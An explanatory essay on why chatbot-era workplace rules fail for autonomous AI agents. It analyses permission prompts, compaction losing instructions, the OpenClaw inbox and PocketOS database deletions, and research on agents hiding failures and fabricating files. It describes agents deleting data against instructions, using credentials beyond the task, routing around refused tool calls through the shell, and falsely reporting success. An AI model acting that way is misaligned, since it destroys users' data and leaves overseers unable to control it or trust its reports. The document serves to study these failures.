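# How the shift from chat tools to autonomous agents breaks user-side safeguards

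## Workplace rules for chatbots and the person they assume

User-side safeguards are the precautions that fall to the person using an AI system rather than the company that built it. At work, they usually take the form of a short policy. Employers began writing these policies in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and most of these employers ask their employees to read the system's output before using it, check its facts, and keep confidential information out of their prompts.

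Those policies were written with chat tools in mind. A chat tool is an AI system that answers a prompt (the text a user types in) with text or other content, and changes nothing in the world until a person uses the answer. Employers are now also deploying agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with little or no human direction at each step. For example, an agent can write a letter promising a refund, send it and pay the refund, while a chat tool can only write the letter.

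People take all the standard precautions either before typing something into the system or after reading its output. A chat tool always leaves time for this because its output just stays on the screen. For an agent, somebody has to build in a pause, and somebody has to be paying attention when it happens.

A single product often includes both chat tools and agents. ChatGPT started as a chat tool and now contains agents as well, so an employer can learn little from the product's name about which kind its staff are using. The difference depends on whether the system, as set up for a given job, can change anything without a person putting its output to use.

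### One complaint, handled with a chat tool

Suppose a customer emails a furniture shop to complain that it charged her twice for a $180 chair. An employee uses a chat tool to help write the reply.

He types a prompt. If he follows company policy, he leaves out the customer's name, address and card details and describes the problem in general terms. The tool returns a draft with an apology, a statement that refunds take five working days, and the offer of a voucher. The shop has no vouchers, so he deletes that sentence. He looks up the refund period and finds it is ten days. Then he opens the billing system, confirms that there are two charges, and issues the refund himself. He pastes the letter into his mail program, adds the customer's name and presses send.

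A checkpoint is a moment when a person can stop an output before it has an effect, and this small job has several. The employee can stop when he reads the draft, when he pastes it, and when he looks over the finished email. The refund never passes through the chat tool. These checkpoints are a side effect of the tool only being able to display text, which means a person has to copy the text to wherever it will be used.

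### The same complaint, handled by an agent

Now suppose the shop has connected an agent to its complaints mailbox, order records and billing system. The employee types one sentence asking it to resolve the billing complaints that came in overnight.

The model inside the agent does the same thing as the model inside the chat tool: it takes in text and produces text. The difference is in what surrounds it. Some of the text it produces takes the form of a tool call, a structured request to do something, such as run a command, send an email or read a file. "Structured" means that the request follows a fixed format which ordinary software can read, for instance the name of a refund function, an order number and an amount. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information, executes its tool calls and enforces permissions. Together they run in a loop:

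1. The employee states a goal. The harness passes it to the model, along with the employer's standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call. Here, it is a request to read the newest email in the complaints folder.
3. The harness compares the call with its permissions. Depending on the settings, it lets the call run, blocks it, or holds it until someone has approved it.
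4. The harness executes the call and gets back a result, in this case the text of the customer's email.
5. The harness adds that result to everything the model has received so far and runs the model again.
6. The model produces the next tool call in light of the result, and the loop goes round until the model produces a closing message, the harness reaches some limit on steps or time, or a person interrupts.

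The agent might need only five turns to handle the chair complaint: read the email, look up the order, check the refund rules, issue the refund, and send the reply. It then starts on the next complaint.

The employer chose the connections, and the employee then chose the goal. After that, the main place for a checkpoint is step 3, where the harness can show a permission prompt, a message asking the user to approve or refuse one proposed tool call, such as a $180 refund on this order. This is the nearest equivalent to the moment before pressing send. But an allow rule, a standing setting, can let a class of tool calls run without a prompt. A shop might reasonably write one for refunds under $200 and another for replies to customers who have already written in. With both in place, the agent can answer the chair complaint and issue the refund without anyone's approval. The employee can still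 watch the agent work and interrupt it, or read the record after the money and the letter have been sent.

Employers can also let an agent act without asking for approval if they limit what it can access. One way is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works partly this way. In an April 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI explains that most of Codex's actions run in the sandbox without approval and only a small fraction need review. Sandboxes suit programming better than customer service, because an agent that answers customers is of no use without access to the mailbox and the billing system.

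The furniture shop is invented, but companies already sell this arrangement. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product that answers customers by phone and chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent handles a billing issue from start to finish. It works out the request, verifies the customer, looks up the account, applies company policy and takes an "approved action". The approval seems to be given mostly in advance, when the client company sets out what the agent may do, when it needs permission and when a person should take over. On OpenAI's English-language support line, Presence resolves 75% of incoming issues without human assistance. That figure includes any calls in which the agent only answered a question and changed nothing in an account, so it is an upper bound on how often the agent acts unobserved. It does mean that most callers hear an answer no employee has read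 first.

### The rules as employers wrote them

Boston issued guidance early. In *City of Boston Interim Guidelines for Using Generative AI*, the city's chief information officer, Garces (2023), told staff to "Fact Check and review all content generated by AI", especially content for public communication or decision making. He warned that the systems produce clear prose that might be inaccurate, outdated or made up, and he made employees responsible for checking the claims through independent research. He also told staff to keep sensitive and private information out of their prompts, because the companies running the tools might use those prompts and residents' details could end up with other people.

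The guidelines show in detail how much work Garces expected of staff who used AI tools. Staff were to read the whole original document before basing a decision on an AI summary. If the tool wrote in a language they did not understand, they were to consult someone proficient before using the text. Programmers were to understand what code does before putting it into production.

Other governments adopted nearly the same rules. The top three in San Francisco Digital Services' *AI Guidelines* are to fact-check AI content before using it, disclose the use of AI, and never enter sensitive information into public tools. The City of Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires a human to review, edit, fact-check, validate and test AI content "before official use". The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, since replaced by a broader framework, told officials, "Never put sensitive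 information or personal data into these tools." It also required them to verify every fact against other reliable sources before using it, however authoritative it sounded. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* tells public servants to assume that anything they enter into a public tool could become public.

Governments publish their staff rules, but most companies do not, so company rules are harder to examine. One indication of what they contain is a template that an American employment law firm offers to employers, Fisher Phillips' *Acceptable Use of Generative AI Tools [Sample Policy]*. It requires that answers from AI tools "must always be carefully verified by a human" and bars employees from uploading confidential company information or anyone's personal information. AI developers give their users similar advice. OpenAI's *Responsible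 and safe use* advises ChatGPT users to keep a human in the loop for important work.

### What the rules take for granted

Each of these rules suits chat tools well because it relies on a person moving information in and out of the tool, at a person's pace.

| Rule | Who moves the information | When the person steps in | How fast things go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review output before use | The employee copies the output to the place where it takes effect | After the system has finished, before anything has happened | As fast as the employee reads |
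| Check the facts | The employee takes each claim to another source | Before anyone relies on the claim | As fast as the employee can do research |
| Keep confidential data out of prompts | The employee types or pastes in everything the system receives | Before submitting the prompt | As fast as the employee types |

San Francisco's policy calls for a fact check before use, and Cambridge's calls for review before official use. Both assume that producing something and using it are separate events, as they are with a chat tool. When an agent issues a refund, the tool call can be executed a fraction of a second after the agent produces it, and only what the harness does at step 3 separates the two events.

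A chat tool also works at its user's pace, producing nothing further until the user types again. If the furniture shop's employee goes to lunch, the complaint goes unanswered until he returns, and a mistake in one letter can't spread to another until he writes the next. The rules therefore didn't need to cover how quickly a reviewer must react or how many outputs one person can review in a day.

The confidentiality rule makes a narrower assumption about where the danger lies. Garces and the British and Australian officials all worried that the company running the chatbot might store what employees typed or train on it. They wanted employees to filter the input, which works as long as employees are its only source. In the agent version of the chair complaint, the employee typed one harmless sentence, and the agent then fetched the customer's name, order and payment history from the shop's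 own systems. The employee followed the rule exactly, but it protected none of this information.

One clause in the Fisher Phillips template forbids employees to integrate an AI tool with internal company software without written permission from their supervisor and the IT department. Because it governs what the tool connects to, it comes closer to addressing agents than the other clauses, which govern what someone types or reads. But the template covers only tools that the company has not approved or installed, so it does not apply to an agent that the company supplies.

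The rules on responsibility also assume a person who reviews the output. Garces compared generative AI to autocorrect: if autocorrect changes the meaning of a sentence, the person who wrote it is still responsible. This is fair when that person saw the sentence and chose to send it. Boston has revised its rules twice since then, and the March 2026 version still makes employees ultimately responsible for their work product and its downstream impact. Part of the confidentiality rule now depends on the tool rather than the individual prompt: city-developed tools may handle any kind of data, approved outside tools may handle data of low or medium sensitivity, and staff may not use any other tools for city work. The policy also bars some uses outright, such as deciding who is eligible for a city service. But it still defines generative AI as technology that creates content from inputs or prompts,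 and it does not mention agents. An employee who wants to use one can write to the city's technology department, as the policy recommends for any use the city's guidelines do not cover.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Employees often ignored these rules. Checking a draft properly can take longer than writing it, and the tool's appeal was that it saved time. The UK government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* describes someone who privately uses a generative AI tool for a report or administrative work and forgets to check the output, or has no time to. It warns that such lapses go unnoticed until the problem grows. Fisher Phillips wrote its template for employees who use AI tools "with or without your [the employer's] knowledge", which suggests that the firm's lawyers expected some of the use to be secret. The toolkit's scenario and the template's precautions show that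 officials and lawyers took the problem seriously, but neither document gives figures for how large it was.

Agents should therefore be compared with the way clerks used chatbots in practice. Often a clerk skimmed the draft and sent it, and an agent that looks up the actual refund period may well make fewer mistakes than that clerk. Clerks rarely verified every line, so it would be unfair to hold every unreviewed agent action to that standard.

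Even the careless clerk had to paste the letter and press send. He saw the customer's name as he did it, and he could send only so many letters in an hour. He had to take these steps even when he followed the rule badly, and he probably noticed a problem now and then that nobody was looking for. An agent can send the letters without anyone taking these steps.

### An agent at work in late 2026

Office workers can now use agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which the company announced as "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots* on September 29, 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists ordinary jobs for them: scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing code.

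According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, every dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a browser, and OpenAI's plugins let it use over 4,000 apps. The user can give the dot a goal and close the chat, and it keeps working in the background and sends back questions and progress reports. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, adds that users can open the dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, and that with permission it can also work directly on their laptops. The dot keeps its context across channels, so a project that began in ChatGPT can move to a team's Slack channel without a new briefing.

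A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help. During that time, it can read the user's connected apps but cannot send or change anything in them. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

Users give their dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). They can also review the work, change its direction or pause the dot at any time, according to OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot*. Actions that could involve a user's accounts or share information must first pass auto-review, a separate check that replaces a permission prompt at step 3 of the loop. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. In December OpenAI added a view of background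 work where users can monitor, stop or redirect tasks, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). A person can therefore step in at many points, but unlike a chat tool, a dot keeps working without waiting for them unless OpenAI's defaults or the user's own settings make it wait.

By December 2, dots were on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's plan for large organizations, according to the company's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Administrators can opt out, but an employer that does nothing will have agents inside a tool it approved as a chatbot, under a policy it wrote for a chatbot.

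The old policies fit even less well with the specialist dot, a further version that OpenAI has previewed. An employer would give a specialist dot its own identity and credentials for a single job, and OpenAI has tried this internally for procurement and invoice processing. An employer can tell the owner of a personal dot to review its work, but has to name someone to do this for a specialist dot.

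OpenAI's advice to users is much the same as it was for chatbots. Riley reports that the company tells them to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes". The tester with the forgotten invoice could easily do so because the dot had stopped and the invoice was in front of him. But someone who hands over a project in the evening has to decide beforehand which steps will be consequential and set the dot to stop at them.

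## Review before use: how the checkpoint disappears

A user or employer can make an agent wait for a person either by setting the harness to hold certain tool calls until someone approves them or by telling the model to ask first. The harness holds those calls whatever text the model produces, but the instruction works only if the model keeps following it. The two precautions may still feel the same to the person taking them.

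The rule to review output before using it needs at least one of these arrangements to work. It can fail in four ways:

- The harness shows no permission prompt, because the user has switched prompts off or a broad allow rule covers the action.
- The prompt shows a command, and the user can't tell from it what the command will do.
- The request to ask first was only an instruction to the model, and the model lost it or didn't follow it.
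- The action finishes before anyone can react.

### 290 reports of agents damaging files

Some evidence on how these failures happen comes from programming. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where software projects publicly track faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

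Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw that hadn't visibly hurt anyone. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

A single report could have more than one cause. In 80 reports (28%), the user had let actions run without approving them. In 31 (11%), the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a sensible decision. In 28 (10%), the harness dropped one of the user's instructions when it shortened a long session. In 38, the model ignored an instruction. The study has no category for actions that finished too quickly to stop, so it doesn't measure how common those are.

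These figures don't measure how often review fails. Someone who reads a prompt and refuses a bad deletion has no reason to file a GitHub report, so the reports leave out nearly all the cases where review worked. The count of automatic approvals could also be too low, since people may not mention that they had turned prompts off.

### Switching the prompts off

Many programming agents have a setting, which users call "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"), that runs every action without an approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues point out that the alternative to this seemingly reckless setting can be answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

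If a user spends 30 seconds carefully reading each of an agent's 200 actions before approving it, the review takes 100 minutes. The furniture shop's agent needs about five tool calls per complaint, so it would reach 200 actions after 40 complaints. If the employee could have answered each complaint himself in five minutes, all 40 would have taken him 200 minutes, so careful approval takes half as long as doing the work himself. He also can't leave the approvals until the end of the day, because the agent stops at every prompt and waits for him.

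The shop could set the harness to prompt only for actions that change something. Three of the five calls just look things up, which leaves a refund and a reply for each complaint, or 80 prompts and 40 minutes of reading. This is much better, but the employee still gets 80 similar requests in a row, nearly all harmless. If his attention slips and he spends three seconds on each, he finishes in four minutes, and the approval log looks the same as if he had read every one.

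Users usually avoid repeated approval requests by setting allow rules. As *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, settings such as "always allow" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replace many decisions with one made in advance. The user makes it before seeing most of the actions it will cover. The furniture shop's rule for refunds under $200, for instance, would let the agent refund the same $180 charge twice, because the rule checks only the amount.

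A user who turns off a safeguard may not see the consequences until much later. In one report in the study by Zhong and colleagues, a user of Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Even when the user changes nothing, three of the six harnesses the researchers compared in detail let the agent write to any file in the project.

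A history of approvals is weak evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that uses past approvals to decide what to stop asking about could therefore ask even less because a tired user kept clicking "approve".

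Users who don't want to hand over that much control can watch the agent instead, but this also takes time. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes early users of long-running agents who checked logs and stepped in when something went wrong. Goldman repeats an investor's story about a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents.

### Approving a command without knowing its effect

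An employee reviewing a chatbot's draft letter sees the words the customer will receive, but an agent's permission prompt often shows a command whose effect happens elsewhere.

In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The approval prompt showed a small program that checked that the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for the result. A programmer could work through this in about a minute, but most office workers couldn't. One option was to approve the command and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who chose that option for this harmless edit would also create a rule allowing later edits made with the same command.

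Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains. The researchers also describe a hypothetical attack in which an agent builds a program that relies on a component someone has tampered with. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but when the user approves it, the component reads the user's key for logging in to other computers. Reading the prompt more slowly wouldn't help, because the key doesn't appear in it.

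The same thing can happen without any code. A prompt to refund $180 on an order shows the furniture shop's employee the amount and the order number, but not that a colleague refunded the same charge yesterday. To find that out, he has to open the billing system, as he did when he used a chat tool, and 30 seconds is probably not enough time.

A user who refuses a command may not prevent what the command was meant to do. In 77 of the 290 reports, the harness had rules for its built-in file tools, but the agent could get around them by typing commands into a shell, the text interface for controlling a computer. For instance, if the harness blocked the file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent could print the same file with a shell command. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is useful when the obstacle is a missing program,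 but it can also lead them to work around a user's refusal.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and controlled by text message from her phone.

Yue had used the agent for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and it had worked well. Then she pointed it at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started removing emails anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced her account on his blog, describes a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept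 running commands, including one with a note about trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. In a later message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had trashed or archived "hundreds." Some news reports said it wiped the entire inbox, which is more than the agent described in that message.

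Yue said that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, and that her instruction got lost. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and each email the agent reads takes up some of that space. When the window is nearly full, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a summary. OpenClaw's documentation page *Compaction* explains that the most recent messages stay unchanged and the complete conversation remains on disk. But from then on, the model receives only the summary and the recent messages.

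An instruction given at the start of a job is among the oldest text in the context window, so it is among the first to be summarized. Weeks of testing could have missed this problem because a small inbox might never fill the window and trigger compaction. An employer that tests an agent on a few sample records could miss it for the same reason.

Several research groups have since tested whether compaction drops instructions like Yue's. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modeled on her case. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. The agent obeyed at first, but compaction then removed that condition and left a summary that described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The researchers also built a broader set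 of tests for such conditions, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the compaction methods in those tests kept only 17% of user constraints on average. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them.

Compaction seems to fall most heavily on the instructions that matter for safety. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. One reason may be that an agent can often recover the description of a program from the files it has already written, while "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation. *Governance Decay* (2026), which covers seven families of models and four compaction methods, offers a related explanation.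 The summary is meant to let the work continue, so it records where the task stands and leaves out the old rules. Without those rules, agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action carried it out.

These experiments make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't confirm it for her inbox. She wasn't certain of it either. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she said she might have missed one. When she asked the agent afterward whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This answer doesn't rule out the compaction theory, because her question repeated the rule, and the agent could have answered the same way whether or not the rule was in its context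 during the deletions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) treats the whole episode as something Yue reported.

Compaction also doesn't explain why her messages failed to stop the agent, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers' suggestion that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain message "stop". If they are right, the harness may have passed "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary text. The harness would then have enforced neither Yue's request to wait nor her request to stop.

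The agent told Yue that it had now written her rule into its memory, a file that survives compaction. This should help with forgetting, but it wouldn't help with the 38 reports in which models ignored an instruction. One of those agents said that it gets absorbed in the problem and skips checking the rules. OpenClaw's documentation now describes further protections, such as keeping a copy of the user's current request in the summary through repeated compactions. But if a summary keeps failing its quality checks, OpenClaw uses the best one it has so that the session can continue, and according to the documentation, older details and pending requests may be lost. A permission prompt for deletions wouldn't have depended on the summary.

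### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the fullest account. The company's founder, Crane, published the post the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

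By his account, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he says he didn't know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume and the backups Railway kept with it in nine seconds.

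In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the central facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to delete a production volume. He also confirms that Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send it commands, carried out the deletion at once. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent.

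Other details, including the nine seconds, the original task and the safety rules Crane had given the agent, come only from Crane. Railway's account differs from his on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular uses, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the option wasn't obvious when creating a token. Crane also believed that the backups were gone, which turned out to be wrong.

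The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had violated every principle it was given. A model answers questions about its past actions by generating text, as it does with any other question, so the answer isn't a record of what went on when it sent the command. Many news reports nevertheless quoted the confession as if it settled the matter. The agent may well have guessed about staging, but nobody can establish that from the confession alone. One of the rules the agent said it had broken also doesn't strictly apply, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had deleted a disk through Railway's API.

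Crane doesn't say whether he had switched off Cursor's permission prompts or an allow rule had let the command through. If a prompt had appeared, it would have shown "volumeDelete" and a volume number, and a careful reader would probably have stopped at "volumeDelete". But the command didn't show that the volume held production data, so someone who knew the agent was working in staging could have made the same wrong guess the agent described.

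Crane had no time to stop the deletion after the command went out. It took nine seconds, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but was much too late. Yue had a few minutes and could see what her agent was doing, but she still had to run to another computer to stop it.

Railway had a checkpoint in its dashboard, where a customer who deleted a volume had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, which had no such delay because its usual callers were scripts that someone had written in advance. Other companies have probably made the same choice, putting their "are you sure?" messages on the screens where a person would click. An employer can't assume that an agent will ever use those screens.

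The deletion left PocketOS's customers, which are car rental companies, with no record of the people who came to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest, but on April 27 he posted that it had, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS now has all its data back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

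Crane put most of the blame on Railway and some on Cursor, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X thought PocketOS was at least as much at fault. They have a point, since the company had left a powerful token where an agent could find it. But Crane says he didn't know what the token could do, and he wouldn't have learned it by following a rule to review the agent's output.

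In both cases the person found out quickly. This seems to be common. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where the timing was clear. Users could rely less on the agent to point it out, because in 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. But noticing immediately often didn't save the files. Among the reports that say whether the user could undo the damage, 31% describe an easy fix, 29% a laborious one, and 40% a loss that was partly or wholly permanent.

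## Fact checking: when an error becomes the next step

Crane and Yue could tell at once that something was wrong, because their data was disappearing. A refund on the wrong order or a figure taken from the wrong file is much harder to notice. Chatbot policies try to catch mistakes like these with another standard rule, which tells employees to check facts before relying on them.

The rule suits a chat tool because the facts to check are all in the draft. The furniture shop's employee read that refunds take five working days, looked it up, and changed the number to ten. The wrong number hadn't affected anything else, and he could check the claims in any order and stop when he had checked them all.

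Suppose another customer writes to say that the shop charged her twice in October. The shop did charge her twice for a lamp, but she also bought two chairs that month at $180 each, in separate orders because one was a present. The shop's agent looks through her payments, sees two charges of $180, and mistakes the second for the duplicate. It cancels that order, tells the warehouse not to ship the chair, refunds $180, and writes to tell her that the shop has refunded a duplicate charge.

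If the employee checks this letter against the billing system, he finds a canceled order marked as a duplicate and a $180 refund, as the letter says. But the agent created both records a minute earlier. To find the mistake, he would have to go through the customer's October payments himself, and the letter gives him no reason to. Each step after the first mistake was also reasonable in itself, since a shop should cancel and refund a duplicate order.

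### How errors add up over 40 steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step will therefore make at least one error in about a third of 40-step jobs (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67) and about 63% of 100-step jobs. To complete 99% of 40-step jobs without an error, it could make only about one error in 4,000 steps.

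Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never goes back to fix one. Neither assumption is quite true of real agents. The table uses invented numbers to show how the 67% changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption, with 1% of steps going wrong on average | Chance of no uncorrected error in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the agent repairs none | 67% |
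| The agent repairs half of its errors before they affect anything | 82% |
| The agent repairs nine in ten | 96% |
| All the errors fall in one job out of ten, where 10% of steps go wrong | 90% |

An agent can repair only the errors it finds out about. A programming agent that mistypes the name of a function usually gets an error message and tries again. But if an agent refunds the wrong order, the shop's billing system accepts the refund like any other, so the agent gets no error message.

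Errors can also make later errors more likely. The chance of a clean run stays at 67%, because it depends only on the error rate before the first error, but the other third of jobs get worse. If errors are independent, a job with at least one error has 1.2 on average. If the error rate rises to 10% after the first error, the average is about three.

The formula is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent. It also counts harmless errors, such as opening the wrong email and closing it again. But it shows why an agent that seems almost always right on single steps can still get many long jobs wrong.

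In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on how people oversee automated systems. They list several errors that cascade through an agent's later steps: calling a tool that doesn't exist, calling a real tool with the wrong parameters, and misrepresenting what a tool returned. They argue that people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing outputs alone. They also cite Yin and colleagues, who found that training models to reason better made such errors more common, so better reasoning may not solve the problem by itself.

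### Guessing which job to cancel

When an agent makes a tool call, it fills in values called parameters, such as an order number or an amount. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example of an agent guessing a parameter, adapted from the company's log of its own agents' misbehavior. A user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs there and tried to delete the one with the closest matching name, which might have been someone else's.

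A chat tool would have explained how to cancel a job and left the user to pick which one, and he would probably have recognized his own. Much of an agent's appeal is that the user can leave out such details, but the agent then has to fill them in. The furniture shop's employee leaves out nearly everything when he asks the agent to resolve the overnight complaints. If two customers are called Maria Garcia, the agent has to choose between them, and its report that it refunded Maria Garcia will be true even if it chose the wrong one.

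Showing the user the tool call may not help, because a job number looks the same whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in the automated reviewer that can replace Claude Code's permission prompts. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the tools' results because they might contain hidden instructions. If the user never named the job, the reviewer can't check whether the job number came from a real search.

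Agents also guess what a resource is for. Anthropic's list of reasons agents take dangerous actions includes mistaking a shared resource for one used only for testing. The PocketOS agent gave a similar explanation for deleting the production database, though its account is weak evidence.

### Files that agents made up

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when they can't get the information they need. They gave 11 models 200 tasks, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, that they had deliberately made impossible to complete as requested. Some tasks required the agent to answer a question from an attached file, and others to find a document online, download it and then use it. The researchers disabled tools, supplied files without the answer, or asked for documents that didn't exist. They didn't tell the agents to deceive anyone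 or put explicit pressure on them to succeed. GPT-5, one of the 11 models, judged whether each agent had disclosed the problem, including in its own answers.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Didn't report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | Didn't report this | 76% | 55% and 90% |
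| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was next to it | Used the other file without saying so | 54% | 2.5% and 90% |
| It had no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72% | 30% and 97.5% |
| It had no download tool | Made a fake file | 22% | 5% and 42.5% |
| The document didn't exist | Didn't report this | 61% | 0% and 82.5% |
| The document didn't exist | Made a fake file | 45% | 0% and 70% |

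The fake files are the clearest case of an agent building on its own error. Agents wrote medical records or policy reports, saved them under the names the user had asked for, and then analyzed them as if they were real downloads. A user who opened the folder would find a file with the right name, and the analysis would match it.

In other cases the agent picked a number when it couldn't find one. One agent found no dose for Xarelto, a blood thinner, but gave a specific figure with a plausible explanation. The logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None" and "No results found!", followed by confident answers. The text the agent was working from often showed that information was missing, but the user had no sign of it.

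Guo and colleagues scored leniently, classing an agent as honest if either its answer or the fake file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote a fake file but consistently labeled it, so it scored 0% for fake files in the last task. The researchers think this is probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. But GPT-5 didn't report the unreadable file in 62.5% of cases, so the training seems to have carried over only partly to a slightly different situation.

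All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them, so these percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current agents. They also apply only to jobs where something has already gone wrong. Suppose an agent runs into an unreadable file in one job out of 20 and hides the failure 62.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 jobs, 50 fail, and the agent reports about 31 of those as successes, along with the 950 that succeeded, so about 3% of its reports of success are false. A manager who checks ten of them at random has a 72% chance of finding nothing wrong.

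### Reports that misstate the work

Guo and colleagues call this behavior agentic upward deception, after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition compares two things: the trajectory τ, which is the full record of what the agent did and what came back, and the final report R, which is usually all the user sees. A function Φ gives 1 if the goal g appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Upward deception occurs when

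Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

which can only happen when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure.

This formula doesn't refer to intent, so an agent that misread an error message and sincerely reported success would count as a deceiver. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer benchmark that also tests whether agents invent tool results or conceal failures, uses a narrower definition: the agent must misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. The difference matters to a developer fixing the problem, but less to the furniture shop, which has told a customer about a nonexistent refund in both cases.

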